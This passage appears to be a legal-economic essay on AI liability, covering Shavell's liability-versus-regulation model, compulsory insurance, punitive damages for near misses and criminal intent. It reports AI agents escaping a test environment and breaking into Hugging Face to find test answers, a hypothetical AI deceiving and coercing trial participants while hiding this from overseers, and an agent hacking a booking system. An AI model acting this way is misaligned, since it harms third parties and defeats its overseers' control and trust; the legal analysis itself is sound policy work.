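| Assets and chance of suit | Liability alone | Best standard alone | Both together | Best standard when both apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | $94.73 | $96.13 | $94.73 | $70 |
| $70,000 and 65% | $96.17 | $96.13 | $96.04 | $76 |
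| $60,000 and 50% | $99.44 | $96.13 | $96.13 | $86.12 |

Liability is clearly better in the top row, and regulation is clearly better in the bottom row. Shavell also favours liability in the middle row, but by his own formulas the standard is better by a few cents, so the two are effectively tied.

### Using both

In the middle row, combining regulation with liability costs least. The regulator lowers its standard from $86.12 to $76, and parties remain liable for the harm they cause. Parties who would cause more than about $31,000 of harm spend more than $76 anyway, because they fear damages. The regulator can therefore set its standard to suit the safer parties and stop making them overspend.

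Joint use helps less in the other two rows. In the top row it saves about a tenth of a cent per party. In the bottom row the threat of damages leads nobody to spend more than $80.06, so liability changes nobody's behaviour once the standard is $86.12. Shavell concludes that, in general, joint use is best when liability is imperfect but still has some force. His example supports this reasoning but shows only a small gain, since the saving in the middle row is nine cents.

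The case for a low standard depends on injurers who meet it still being liable for harm. Shavell notes that obeying a regulation doesn't generally protect an injurer from being sued. If the legislature made compliance a full defence in the middle row but left the standard at $76, everyone would spend exactly $76, and the average cost would rise from $96.04 to $103.52.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a partial exchange of this kind. To encourage developers to join a private regulatory scheme, it would protect those who do from tort claims over users' misuse of their models, though not from claims under statutes. By Shavell's reasoning, this protection would also remove their reason to do more about misuse than the scheme requires. That loss would be smaller if the private regulators could fit their standards to each developer, which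 the regulator in Shavell's model can't do.

### What a machine changes

In this model the firm chooses *x*, so the thing that does the damage need not respond to penalties. One of Shavell's examples elsewhere is a water heater that bursts and damages its owner's house. Fines can't deter a water heater any more than they can deter a robot, and economists have never counted this as an argument against suing its manufacturer. The fact that a machine can't be deterred is therefore not in itself a reason to favour regulation. The theory does favour regulation if the machine makes a lawsuit less likely, makes the possible harm larger than the firm's assets, or keeps the firm from seeing the risk.

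Suppose a developer can run a safety programme that costs $30 million and cuts the chance of a $20 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The programme reduces expected harm by $100 million, well above its cost. Whether the developer pays for it under strict liability depends on how much it expects to save in damages.

| The developer's position | Expected damages saved | Does it pay $30 million? |
|---|---|---|
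| Can pay in full and is sure to be sued | $100 million | Yes |
| Has assets of only $2 billion | $10 million | No |
| Can pay in full, with a one-in-five chance of suit | $20 million | No |
| Believes the risk is a tenth of what it is | $10 million | No |

The answers would be the same even if the threat of punishment could deter the AI system. But AI systems can make the last three positions more common. A victim may not be able to discover whose agent emptied an account, or whether an agent did it at all. A small company can put the same flaw into a million copies of its product. And developers can't always predict what a complex system will do, as Lemley and Casey warned.

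A regulator could require the programme, but the requirement would probably also cover developers who don't need it. Suppose half of developers make systems whose worst accident would cost $2 billion instead of $20 billion. For them, the programme costs $30 million and prevents $10 million of expected harm. Requiring it of everyone yields an average net gain of $25 million per developer. If all developers can pay and are sure to be sued, liability yields a higher average gain of $35 million, because only those with a potential $20 billion accident buy the programme. If no developer can pay more than $2 billion, none buys it under liability and the gain is zero. The requirement would cost more than it saved if fewer than about 22% of developers made systems with the $20 billion risk.

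Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered which developers could pay $20 billion, a figure he chose because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He thought it extremely unlikely that the sum would bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, and quite plausible that it would bankrupt startups such as Mistral and Cohere. OpenAI and Anthropic might have been able to raise the money, unless the disaster had scared investors off. These judgments rest on the companies' finances in mid-2025, which have changed quickly since.

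Trout expected inability to pay to be the industry's main problem but concluded that it wasn't. He gives more weight to the race for market share, founders' overconfidence, and the benefit rivals get from any safety research a developer pays for. Shavell's model has no competitors, so it omits the race and the benefit to rivals. It can represent overconfidence only as a mistake about the size of the risk.

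### When the developer cannot see the risk

Shavell extends the model to cover mistakes of this kind. He splits the harm into a part that only the party knows and a part that only the regulator knows. The second part is the same for everybody and is equally likely to be $0, $10,000 or $20,000. Parties have to choose their level of care without knowing which of these amounts applies. They have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of being sued.

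If the hidden part is $20,000, parties underestimate the danger, and the best policy combines liability with an $81 standard. At $10,000, the best standard drops to $70. At $0, the regulator should set no standard, because parties already overestimate the danger and take more care than they need to. Even here, Shavell finds that liability alone does better than a standard alone, because the regulator still can't tell the parties apart.

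One objection is that the regulator could tell everybody what it knows instead of imposing rules. Shavell replies that some information is too complex or technical to pass on. This may be true for a small haulier carrying a toxic solvent, but it is much less convincing for an AI laboratory.

The extension also assumes that the regulator knows something the developer doesn't. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that government agencies are worse placed to understand advanced AI than the companies that build it. If neither side understands the risk, the developer's ignorance is no reason to let the regulator choose. Weil adds that regulators can compel companies to adopt established safety practices, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. Strict liability gives developers a reason to look for methods that no regulator could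 have listed, provided they expect to pay damages.

### When nobody knows what a court will require

The calculations so far assume strict liability. Under negligence, a developer also has to guess how much care a court will require. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) shows that this uncertainty can make negligence liability inefficient when used alone, and that adding safety regulation can correct the problem. This result holds even if every victim sues and every injurer can pay.

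Suppose each round of safety testing costs $1 million. The fifth round reduces expected harm by $1.2 million and the sixth by only $0.8 million, so testing should stop after five. At that point, $4 million of expected harm remains. The developer thinks a court is equally likely to demand four, five or six rounds. If it stops at five, it has a one-in-three chance of losing, so its expected damages are $1.33 million. A sixth round would eliminate those damages for $1 million, so the developer tests too much.

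Now suppose courts are so unpredictable that they are equally likely to demand no testing or ten rounds. Half the time the developer would owe nothing however little it tested, so the fifth round saves it only $0.6 million in expected damages. The developer therefore stops before the fifth round and tests too little.

Kolstad and colleagues express the general case as a firm minimising

*C*(*x*) + *R*(*x*)*A*(*x*),

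where *C* is the cost of care, *A* is the expected harm and *R* is the chance that the court's standard turns out to be higher than *x*. When uncertainty is small, a little extra care cuts *R* sharply and firms overdo it. When uncertainty is large, extra care hardly changes *R*, and firms do too little because they expect to pay for only part of the harm.

A minimum standard makes firms take more care in both situations, so it helps only if they would otherwise have taken too little. Kolstad and colleagues also conclude that the regulator should set the minimum below the ideal level, because a firm that meets it will still take further care for fear that a court will require more. Shavell reaches the same result for a different reason. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment also titled *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, treat part of the argument as a conjecture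 and complete it with a mild extra assumption.

Kolstad and colleagues use genetic engineering, then a new technology, as their example of large uncertainty. AI now seems a better example, since Trout finds virtually no relevant case law. The argument has two limits. It assumes that a regulator sets and enforces its minimum without error, as Kolstad and colleagues acknowledge. Strict liability would also remove the problem without any regulation, because the court would no longer have to decide how much testing was enough. Weil gives this as one of the reasons for preferring strict liability.

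Death and serious injury may be another reason to use both rules and liability. Damages can't fully compensate the victims, and *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that negligence liability alone is then inefficient if potential victims can change their exposure to the risk.

### Making developers insure

If the problem with liability is that developers can't pay, Shavell lists several ways legislators can try to fix liability before replacing it. They can ban firms with few assets from the activity, though this also shuts out small firms that do more good than harm. They can tax the risk in advance. A firm with $100,000 can't pay for a $1 million spill, but it can pay a $10,000 tax for running a 1% chance of one. Or they can make firms buy liability insurance, which works much like the tax except that an insurer sets the price.

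If the law requires the developer with $2 billion to insure against the full $20 billion, a premium equal to the expected loss is $200 million without the safety programme and $100 million with it. The developer can save $100 million in premiums by spending $30 million on the programme, so it runs the programme. The law has to compel it to insure because most of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on victims.

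This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has run the programme. If it can't, it charges the same premium either way, and the policy removes the $10 million incentive the developer had before. Economists call this weakening of care moral hazard. Shavell points out that when insurers can't observe care, it may be better to forbid liability insurance than to require it.

Insurers' record on this is mixed. Trout describes American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts its premiums to the findings. But in new markets, insurers often sell small policies with many exclusions, price them low to win customers, and wait for losses to learn what they should have charged. Trout expects the same with AI if legislators require many companies to hold policies of around $100 million covering all sorts of harm. The largest developers would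 probably insure themselves through captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company.

Trout would instead require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes only. He would also ban captives of this sort and encourage a specialised insurer that the developers own together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also suggests such a mutual insurer, along with catastrophe bonds, which pass some of the risk to investors. Because the members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, each has a reason to watch the others. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it didn't fund the research.

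Trout also sees a problem with pairing a single insurer with negligence liability. Courts tend to judge care against industry practice, so an insurer that covers the whole industry may prefer to keep that practice undemanding. He thinks strict liability suits compulsory insurance better.

Whether compulsory insurance still counts as ex post liability is debatable. Under Weil's version, the required cover would rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and a developer without an insurer or enough capital of its own could not deploy the model. Weil admits that this is a bit of a hybrid. It is in effect a rule set in advance that restricts deployment, with an insurer doing most of the regulator's job.

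### Damages for near misses

No insurer could cover a trillion-dollar catastrophe, and after a large enough one there might be no working court to sue in. Weil therefore wants courts to charge developers for such risks earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests the harm could have been far worse. Developers would pay punitive damages on top of compensation.

His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble recruiting participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces them and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensation totals $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the hundred participants as punitive damages of $20 million each.

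Weil's essay *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general formula for one plaintiff's share:

*S* = *N* × (*C*<sub>P</sub> / *C*<sub>T</sub>) × (*E*<sub>P</sub> / *E*<sub>A</sub>).

*N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, $2 billion in the example. *C*<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's own compensation, and *C*<sub>T</sub> is the total compensable harm expected from the defendant's conduct. The last fraction measures how closely this type of injury is linked to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's risk also halve the catastrophic risk, *E*<sub>P</sub> is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. Dividing *E*<sub>P</sub> by *E*<sub>A</sub>, the average for all compensable injuries, gives more to plaintiffs whose injuries are more closely linked to the catastrophe. A developer then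 gains little by preventing small accidents in ways that don't reduce the catastrophic risk.

American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness and are reluctant to award a large multiple of compensation. In the clinical trial, the multiple is 200. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules, and he prefers legislation because developers need to know the rule before they deploy.

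Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, also objects that injuries that reliably signal a catastrophic risk may be hard to find, and that courts' estimates of that risk would be improvised and vary widely from case to case. The signal to developers would be so unclear that they might prefer to spend money on lawyers rather than on reducing the risk. Weil replies that anybody who tries to reduce AI risk, including a regulator, has to estimate it at least implicitly, and that a jury would do so with more information than a regulator had before release, because a particular system would already have failed in a particular way. But his formula removes some of that advantage, because it requires the jury to estimate the risk as a reasonable person would have seen it at deployment. The jury could use the failure to decide which dangers to examine, but not to raise its estimate of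 their probability.

Weil concedes a more serious limit, which is that developers may never expect to pay if small accidents of the right kind are unlikely to come before a catastrophe. His formula can compensate only by raising the award as these accidents become less likely, until the developer is judgment-proof again. If a system like the one in the clinical trial had only a one-in-ten chance of injuring those hundred people, the expected compensable harm at deployment would be $1 million rather than $10 million. Punitive damages would then be $200 million per participant, or $20 billion in total, which is the sum that might have bankrupted several of the startups in Trout's survey.

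Tort liability also does not cover some harms. In Weil's example, a company openly publishes a model, foreign laboratories learn enough from it to catch up, and a rival responds by rushing out an unsafe system. No court would hold the first company liable, and Weil accepts that direct regulation may be needed in such cases.

Trout would instead charge for catastrophic risk before any harm occurs. Every developer training a model above a certain size would pay the government a fee for each training run, based on the estimated risk. The estimates would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers, with answers scored in a way meant to reward honesty. The nuclear industry has also paid the American government fees for indemnity, but the government set them by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could lower its fee by building a smaller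 plant but not by running it more safely.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) sets out the objection that state-backed schemes leave the public with the losses while companies keep the profits. Trout answers that governments can't credibly promise to let a vital industry fail or leave disaster victims without help, so they already carry the risk and might as well charge for it. He grants that this doesn't apply to human extinction, which no government could compensate, so for that risk the fee is only a tax on dangerous activity.

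Neither the fee nor compulsory insurance is meant to replace regulation. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) argues that clear liability and mandatory cover would give insurers a reason to study the risks and pay for safer designs, which would then make it easier for regulators to write efficient rules.

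## Which people can be punished when a machine causes harm?

Liability deters only people whom a court might hold liable. When a machine causes harm that nobody planned, several people may have contributed: the user, a safety operator who was supposed to watch the machine, the deployer, the developer, and the executives of either company. A claimant or prosecutor has to prove different things against each of them.

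An injured person who sues for negligence has to show that carelessness and causation are more likely than not. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which for most serious crimes includes proving a guilty mind. The Model Penal Code, a template that many American states have drawn on for their criminal laws, ranks four states of mind. People act purposely if the harm is their aim, knowingly if they are practically certain it will follow, and recklessly if they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and take it anyway. They are criminally negligent if they should have been aware of such a risk and missing it was a gross departure from reasonable care.

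### The gap in criminal intent

Suppose the grocery company sends a robot to collect a returned parcel, and the robot also takes the neighbour's parcel because its software raises its score for every parcel it brings back. A courier who did this deliberately would be guilty of theft. But that crime requires an intention to deprive the owner, which the law does not recognise in a robot, and the manager did not know about the neighbour's parcel. Abbott and Sarch's Hard AI Crimes have the same structure, in that no one person both commits the act and intends it.

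Charging the company does not solve the problem, because a company can have a guilty mind only through somebody who works for it. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) compares two versions of this rule. American law holds a company responsible for crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit. English law is narrower and requires the offender to be a senior manager acting within their authority. An AI agent is neither an employee nor a manager, so there may be no guilty person whose crime a court could attribute to the company.

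Negligence does not require intent, but it usually requires that the harm was foreseeable, which depends largely on how broadly a court describes the harm. If a robot rewarded for each parcel it brings back takes the wrong one, an engineer could easily have foreseen that kind of mistake, but hardly anyone could have foreseen which parcel it would take or when. Courts generally require only that the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not exactly how it happened, which favours the claimant. The defendant will still argue for a narrow description, but that argument is weaker after a second incident, because the company already knew from the first incident what its machine could do.

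### The user

Although users are the easiest people to find, they are often the hardest to blame. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* gives the example of an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class.

Hacking offences generally require the offender to know that the access is unauthorised, or to intend unauthorised access. The user wanted a place in a fitness class and may have assumed that the agent would join a waiting list. His legal position would be worse if he had watched the agent break into another website and then told it to get him in by any means, because he would have known of the risk. A civil claim could succeed without proof of knowledge or intent, if a reasonable person would have given the agent clearer limits. But someone who has lost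 a place in one class is unlikely to sue, and Shavell expected liability to work badly for such small harms.

### The safety operator in Tempe

Some companies employ a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. If that person is not paying attention, a prosecutor can show fault without explaining the software.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, and Uber's engineers had not designed it to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was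 driving. Some months earlier, it had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. In 2019 the county attorney reviewing the case decided there was no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, which in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, and a judge gave her three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash.

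The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the person inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the nearest human operator of an automated system takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even though the operator may have had little control over what the system did. Elish developed the idea from older accidents, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447. The only person tried over the Boeing 737 MAX crashes was also a pilot, but he was a test pilot for Boeing, and a jury acquitted him.

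The Tempe crash fits Elish's description only in part. Vasquez did have control, since she could have braked, and her job was to watch the road. A camera in the car had recorded her looking down. There was no comparable evidence against Uber, whose mistakes were spread over decisions by many employees, none of whom knew that Herzberg would be crossing the road.

As a deterrent, Vasquez's conviction gives other operators a reason to watch the road. However, people are bad at watching a machine that almost always works, and the NTSB criticised Uber for doing too little about this known weakness. Uber could have kept the second operator, or checked the video from inside its cars and removed operators who looked at their phones. Convicting only the operator does little to encourage a company to take such precautions, and may even make it useful for the company to have a human in the driving seat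 to blame.

### Sharing the blame with the maker

Civil courts can divide responsibility, as a jury did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot driver assistance on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She was killed and he was seriously injured. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control.

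He was at least as distracted as Vasquez, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and oversold what it could do. They brought product liability claims, so they had to show that the design was defective or the warnings inadequate, and that this contributed to the harm. They did not have to show that anyone at Tesla intended a crash or could have predicted this one.

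In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee, who had already settled, and 33% to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was roughly $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

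Punitive damages made up more than four-fifths of what Tesla was ordered to pay. Without them, Tesla would have owed only its share of the compensation, about a third of the harm as the jury valued it. Dividing the blame therefore makes the maker liable, but the maker's share can be much less than the harm its product helped to cause.

Benavides and Tempe are hard to compare directly because Benavides was a civil case and Tempe a criminal one, and because Uber's settlement meant that no jury divided the blame for Herzberg's death. Criminal courts do not divide fault into percentages, such as the 33% share in Benavides. A prosecutor can charge both the operator and the company, but has to prove every element of an offence against each.

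### Developers and deployers of AI

Lawyers are now trying to apply the same product liability theories to chatbots. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes claims for strict product liability and negligence, each based on both the design and the warnings. Pleading both theories protects the claimant if the court rejects one. A California judge has since agreed, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), to coordinate a group of such lawsuits as complex cases.

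Under strict liability, claimants would not have to prove negligence. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that judges who think AI benefits society probably won't hold its makers strictly liable as the law now stands. Without strict liability, claimants would have to show that a company was negligent in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its system. Calo accepts that this is harder while nobody has settled what counts as reasonable AI safety practice. He still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing and controls, as he thinks it has in computer security.

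Proving negligence does not always require understanding the model. Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that runs a red light, where a court could infer fault from the event itself. That inference is easy because a working car doesn't run red lights, but it is weaker when an AI agent does something strange on a task nobody had tried before.

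Responsibility is also hard to allocate when one company publishes a model, another hosts it and a third builds an agent on it. Lior thinks the leading laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for hosts and deployers whose choices contributed to the harm. For example, a deployer might be at fault for giving an agent access to customers' accounts, even if the flaw came from the developer. Allocation is simpler in one respect when a machine has no human operator, because no operator can take the blame for others. However, police have sometimes been unable to issue a traffic ticket because there was no driver to receive it.

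### Executives

A company can't be imprisoned, so the threat of prison has to work through individuals. Executives decide budgets and release dates, which Vasquez had no part in. But they are further from the harm, so it is harder to prove that they knew about it.

In civil law, executives are not normally liable just because they hold a senior position. The claimant has to show that the executive took part in the wrongful conduct, directed it or approved it. In a June 2026 lawsuit, the Florida Attorney General seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for conduct the state calls reckless and wilful. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and that the state wants up to $10,000 per violation. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over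 ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas has also named Altman in a consumer protection suit.

Florida prosecutors opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after reading conversations between ChatGPT and Phoenix Ikner, whom the Florida Attorney General identifies as the gunman in a fatal shooting at Florida State University in 2025. Unlike in a robot collision, a person carried out the shooting and can be punished for it. To convict OpenAI as well, prosecutors would ordinarily need to show that someone at the company had a culpable state of mind about what ChatGPT was telling its users.

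American law has one way to convict executives that requires much less, which Slabe illustrates with two Supreme Court cases. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975), the Court upheld the conviction of a company president who had not committed the violation himself, and prosecutors did not have to prove that he had known of it. John Park ran a supermarket chain with a rat-infested warehouse in Baltimore, and he could be convicted because he was in a position to prevent or correct the problem. An executive can escape conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation. However, Park's fine was only $250, and both prosecutions depended on a food and drug statute that already made the underlying conduct a crime. Slabe finds no such offence that squarely covers an AI system's unplanned attack on another company.

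### The Hugging Face incident

Such an attack occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models. Agents running on those models got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they had been looking for the answers to the test.

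Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, never sued and instead formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage. Slabe considers this a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the wider industry, and adds that Hugging Face may have recovered its losses privately. In Shavell's terms, the chance of a suit, *q*, can be low even when the victim knows who caused the harm. The episode also exposes a weakness in Weil's plan to charge developers for near misses. Although OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot", a court can't add punitive damages unless someone sues.

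Public officials and campaign groups acted instead. In *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, Stan (2026) reported on 4 August that fifteen state attorneys general had told the company to preserve all its records of the incident, including any notes that an agent had left for future versions of itself. A preservation letter is not an accusation, but it makes it risky for a company to delete evidence that might show what its employees knew. Alabama followed with a subpoena on 24 August.

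On 29 September a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco with the law firm Gerstein Harrow. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes LASST's position that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". LASST relies on California's computer crime statute, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone else to access it.

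The word "knowingly" is difficult to apply here. LASST argues that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok, as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Even if employees had seen earlier signs of trouble, a court would have to decide whether knowing in general that agents were misbehaving amounts to knowing about this intrusion.

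LASST also cites section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that this prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The section does not make developers strictly liable. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that somebody else was partly at fault. LASST's right to sue may also be in dispute, because the section refers to harm to the plaintiff and LASST was not the one hacked. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

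A few days before California sued, four other nonprofits filed a broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI ask only for a court order. They describe similar incidents at several companies and argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems. They also cite Anthropic's share-offering filing, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

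### California's case

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". His argument concerns people's earlier decision to use a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models that OpenAI knew were dangerous. This largely avoids the question of what anyone intended on the night of the attack. It also means describing the harm broadly, as the kind of thing such agents might do, so that nobody at OpenAI has to have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

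Bonta alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. He may not need to choose between the two in a civil case, but the choice could decide a criminal case, because someone who ignores a warning may be reckless, while someone who misses it is at most negligent.

He also says that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had disclosed only 27 of these incidents publicly, according to Xinhua. Each earlier incident makes it harder for the company to call the next one unforeseeable, as does its long record of warning about AI-powered cyberattacks. No court has ruled on these allegations.

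Bonta accuses OpenAI of violating the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by testing dangerously and misleading the public about its safeguards. He also claims that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a community shares. Judges can order a defendant to end a nuisance, and Bonta wants an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta also wants the company to give up profits from the practices he calls risky. An order to change OpenAI's practices would come after the harm but regulate future tests, so it would work much like a design mandate written by a judge for one company.

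The civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total depends on what counts as one violation. The table shows four possibilities, the last of which is hypothetical.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Each defendant | Both defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| An incident that OpenAI disclosed publicly | 27 | $67,500 | $135,000 |
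| An incident that OpenAI acknowledged to the state | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| An agent that took part in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| A user who read a misleading safety claim | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |

A penalty counted by incident would be far too small to change how a large AI company tests its models, but one counted by person misled could be large enough to do so. California courts have accepted very high counts before. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), which concerned misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge set $1,250 per violation and counted brochures and other communications individually. An appeals court upheld about $302 million of the resulting penalties under the Unfair Competition Law and a related statute on false advertising.

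If a court followed that approach here, most of the penalties would probably be for OpenAI's statements about safety, and little would be for the attack. Other AI companies could then reduce their risk of penalties by making fewer promises, without making their testing safer. Bonta's request for a court order will therefore probably matter more for safety than the penalties.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company also says that it has published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The point about other laboratories could help OpenAI, because courts treat common industry practice as evidence of reasonable care, though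 not as conclusive. It could also hurt OpenAI, because if every laboratory knows that agents can escape control during tests, the company will find it harder to argue that it could not have expected this.

### Objective standards for agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose that courts judge AI by objective standards instead of searching for an intention in the machine. A court would either treat the system as if it intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of its actions, or ask whether its conduct met a standard such as reasonable care. The people and companies that design, deploy and use the system would then be responsible.

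Their main reason is that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an artificial one. Suppose OpenAI had hired 700 human security testers, and they had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on their assignment. Prosecutors could have charged the testers and perhaps OpenAI too, if the testers had acted within the scope of their jobs and for the company's benefit. If the law requires intent, using software instead removes the testers' guilt and, with it, the most direct way to convict the company.

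Ayres and Balkin use defamation as an example. In the United States, a public figure suing over a false statement has to show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Ayres and Balkin argue that a language model has no beliefs about whether its statements are true, so a rule based on the speaker's state of mind would not cover its false statements. They would instead ask whether the developer took reasonable steps to design the system to produce fewer of them.

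Objective standards remove the need to prove a machine's mental state, but as Calo points out, somebody still has to decide what is reasonable. A court would also have to choose whose conduct to judge. It could compare the agent with a careful human doing the same job, or the developer with other careful developers. OpenAI would almost certainly fail the first test, since no careful human tester breaks into another company. It might pass the second if its precautions were as good as its competitors'.

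Strict liability would make that choice unnecessary. Slabe cites Weil's argument that developing frontier AI belongs with dangerous activities such as keeping wild animals. He is sympathetic where the aim is compensation, but he worries that the activities that usually attract strict liability, such as transporting nuclear waste, have narrow benefits, whereas AI has many uses and society may not want less of it. Shavell's analysis suggests a partial answer. A developer who pays for all the harm it causes will still go ahead if its revenue covers the cost, so strict liability discourages too much activity only when much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay the developer. That may well be true of AI research. The dispute matters less for an incident such as the one involving Hugging Face, because the damage was contained and even strict liability would have led to a modest award.

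### Proposals for corporate crimes

Damages also can't express that the conduct was wrong, but Slabe argues that a criminal conviction can. A conviction can support orders to withdraw a model or withhold a capability, and a court can put a convicted company on probation and supervise its compliance programme. He considers two ways to make such convictions possible.

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would change the rule of attribution. If a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the system's conduct would count as the company's, as an employee's does now. Courts could infer the company's state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct. Existing corporate criminal law would then apply, so no separate offence for AI would be needed. Slabe objects that a pattern may be difficult and expensive to prove, and that attribution ignores the quality of the company's safeguards,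 so a laboratory that had taken every sensible precaution would be treated the same as one that had taken none.

Slabe would create a new offence, modelled on a British statute of 2023 under which a large organisation is guilty if an associated person commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent it. In his version the prosecution would have to prove that:

- an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute
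- the defendant developed and deployed the system, which includes using it internally.

Prosecutors would not have to prove that the system knew or intended anything. The company could avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe describes this as essentially a negligence offence with the burden of persuasion reversed. The burden falls on the side that holds the test records, which helps when prosecutors can't easily find out what happened inside a laboratory.

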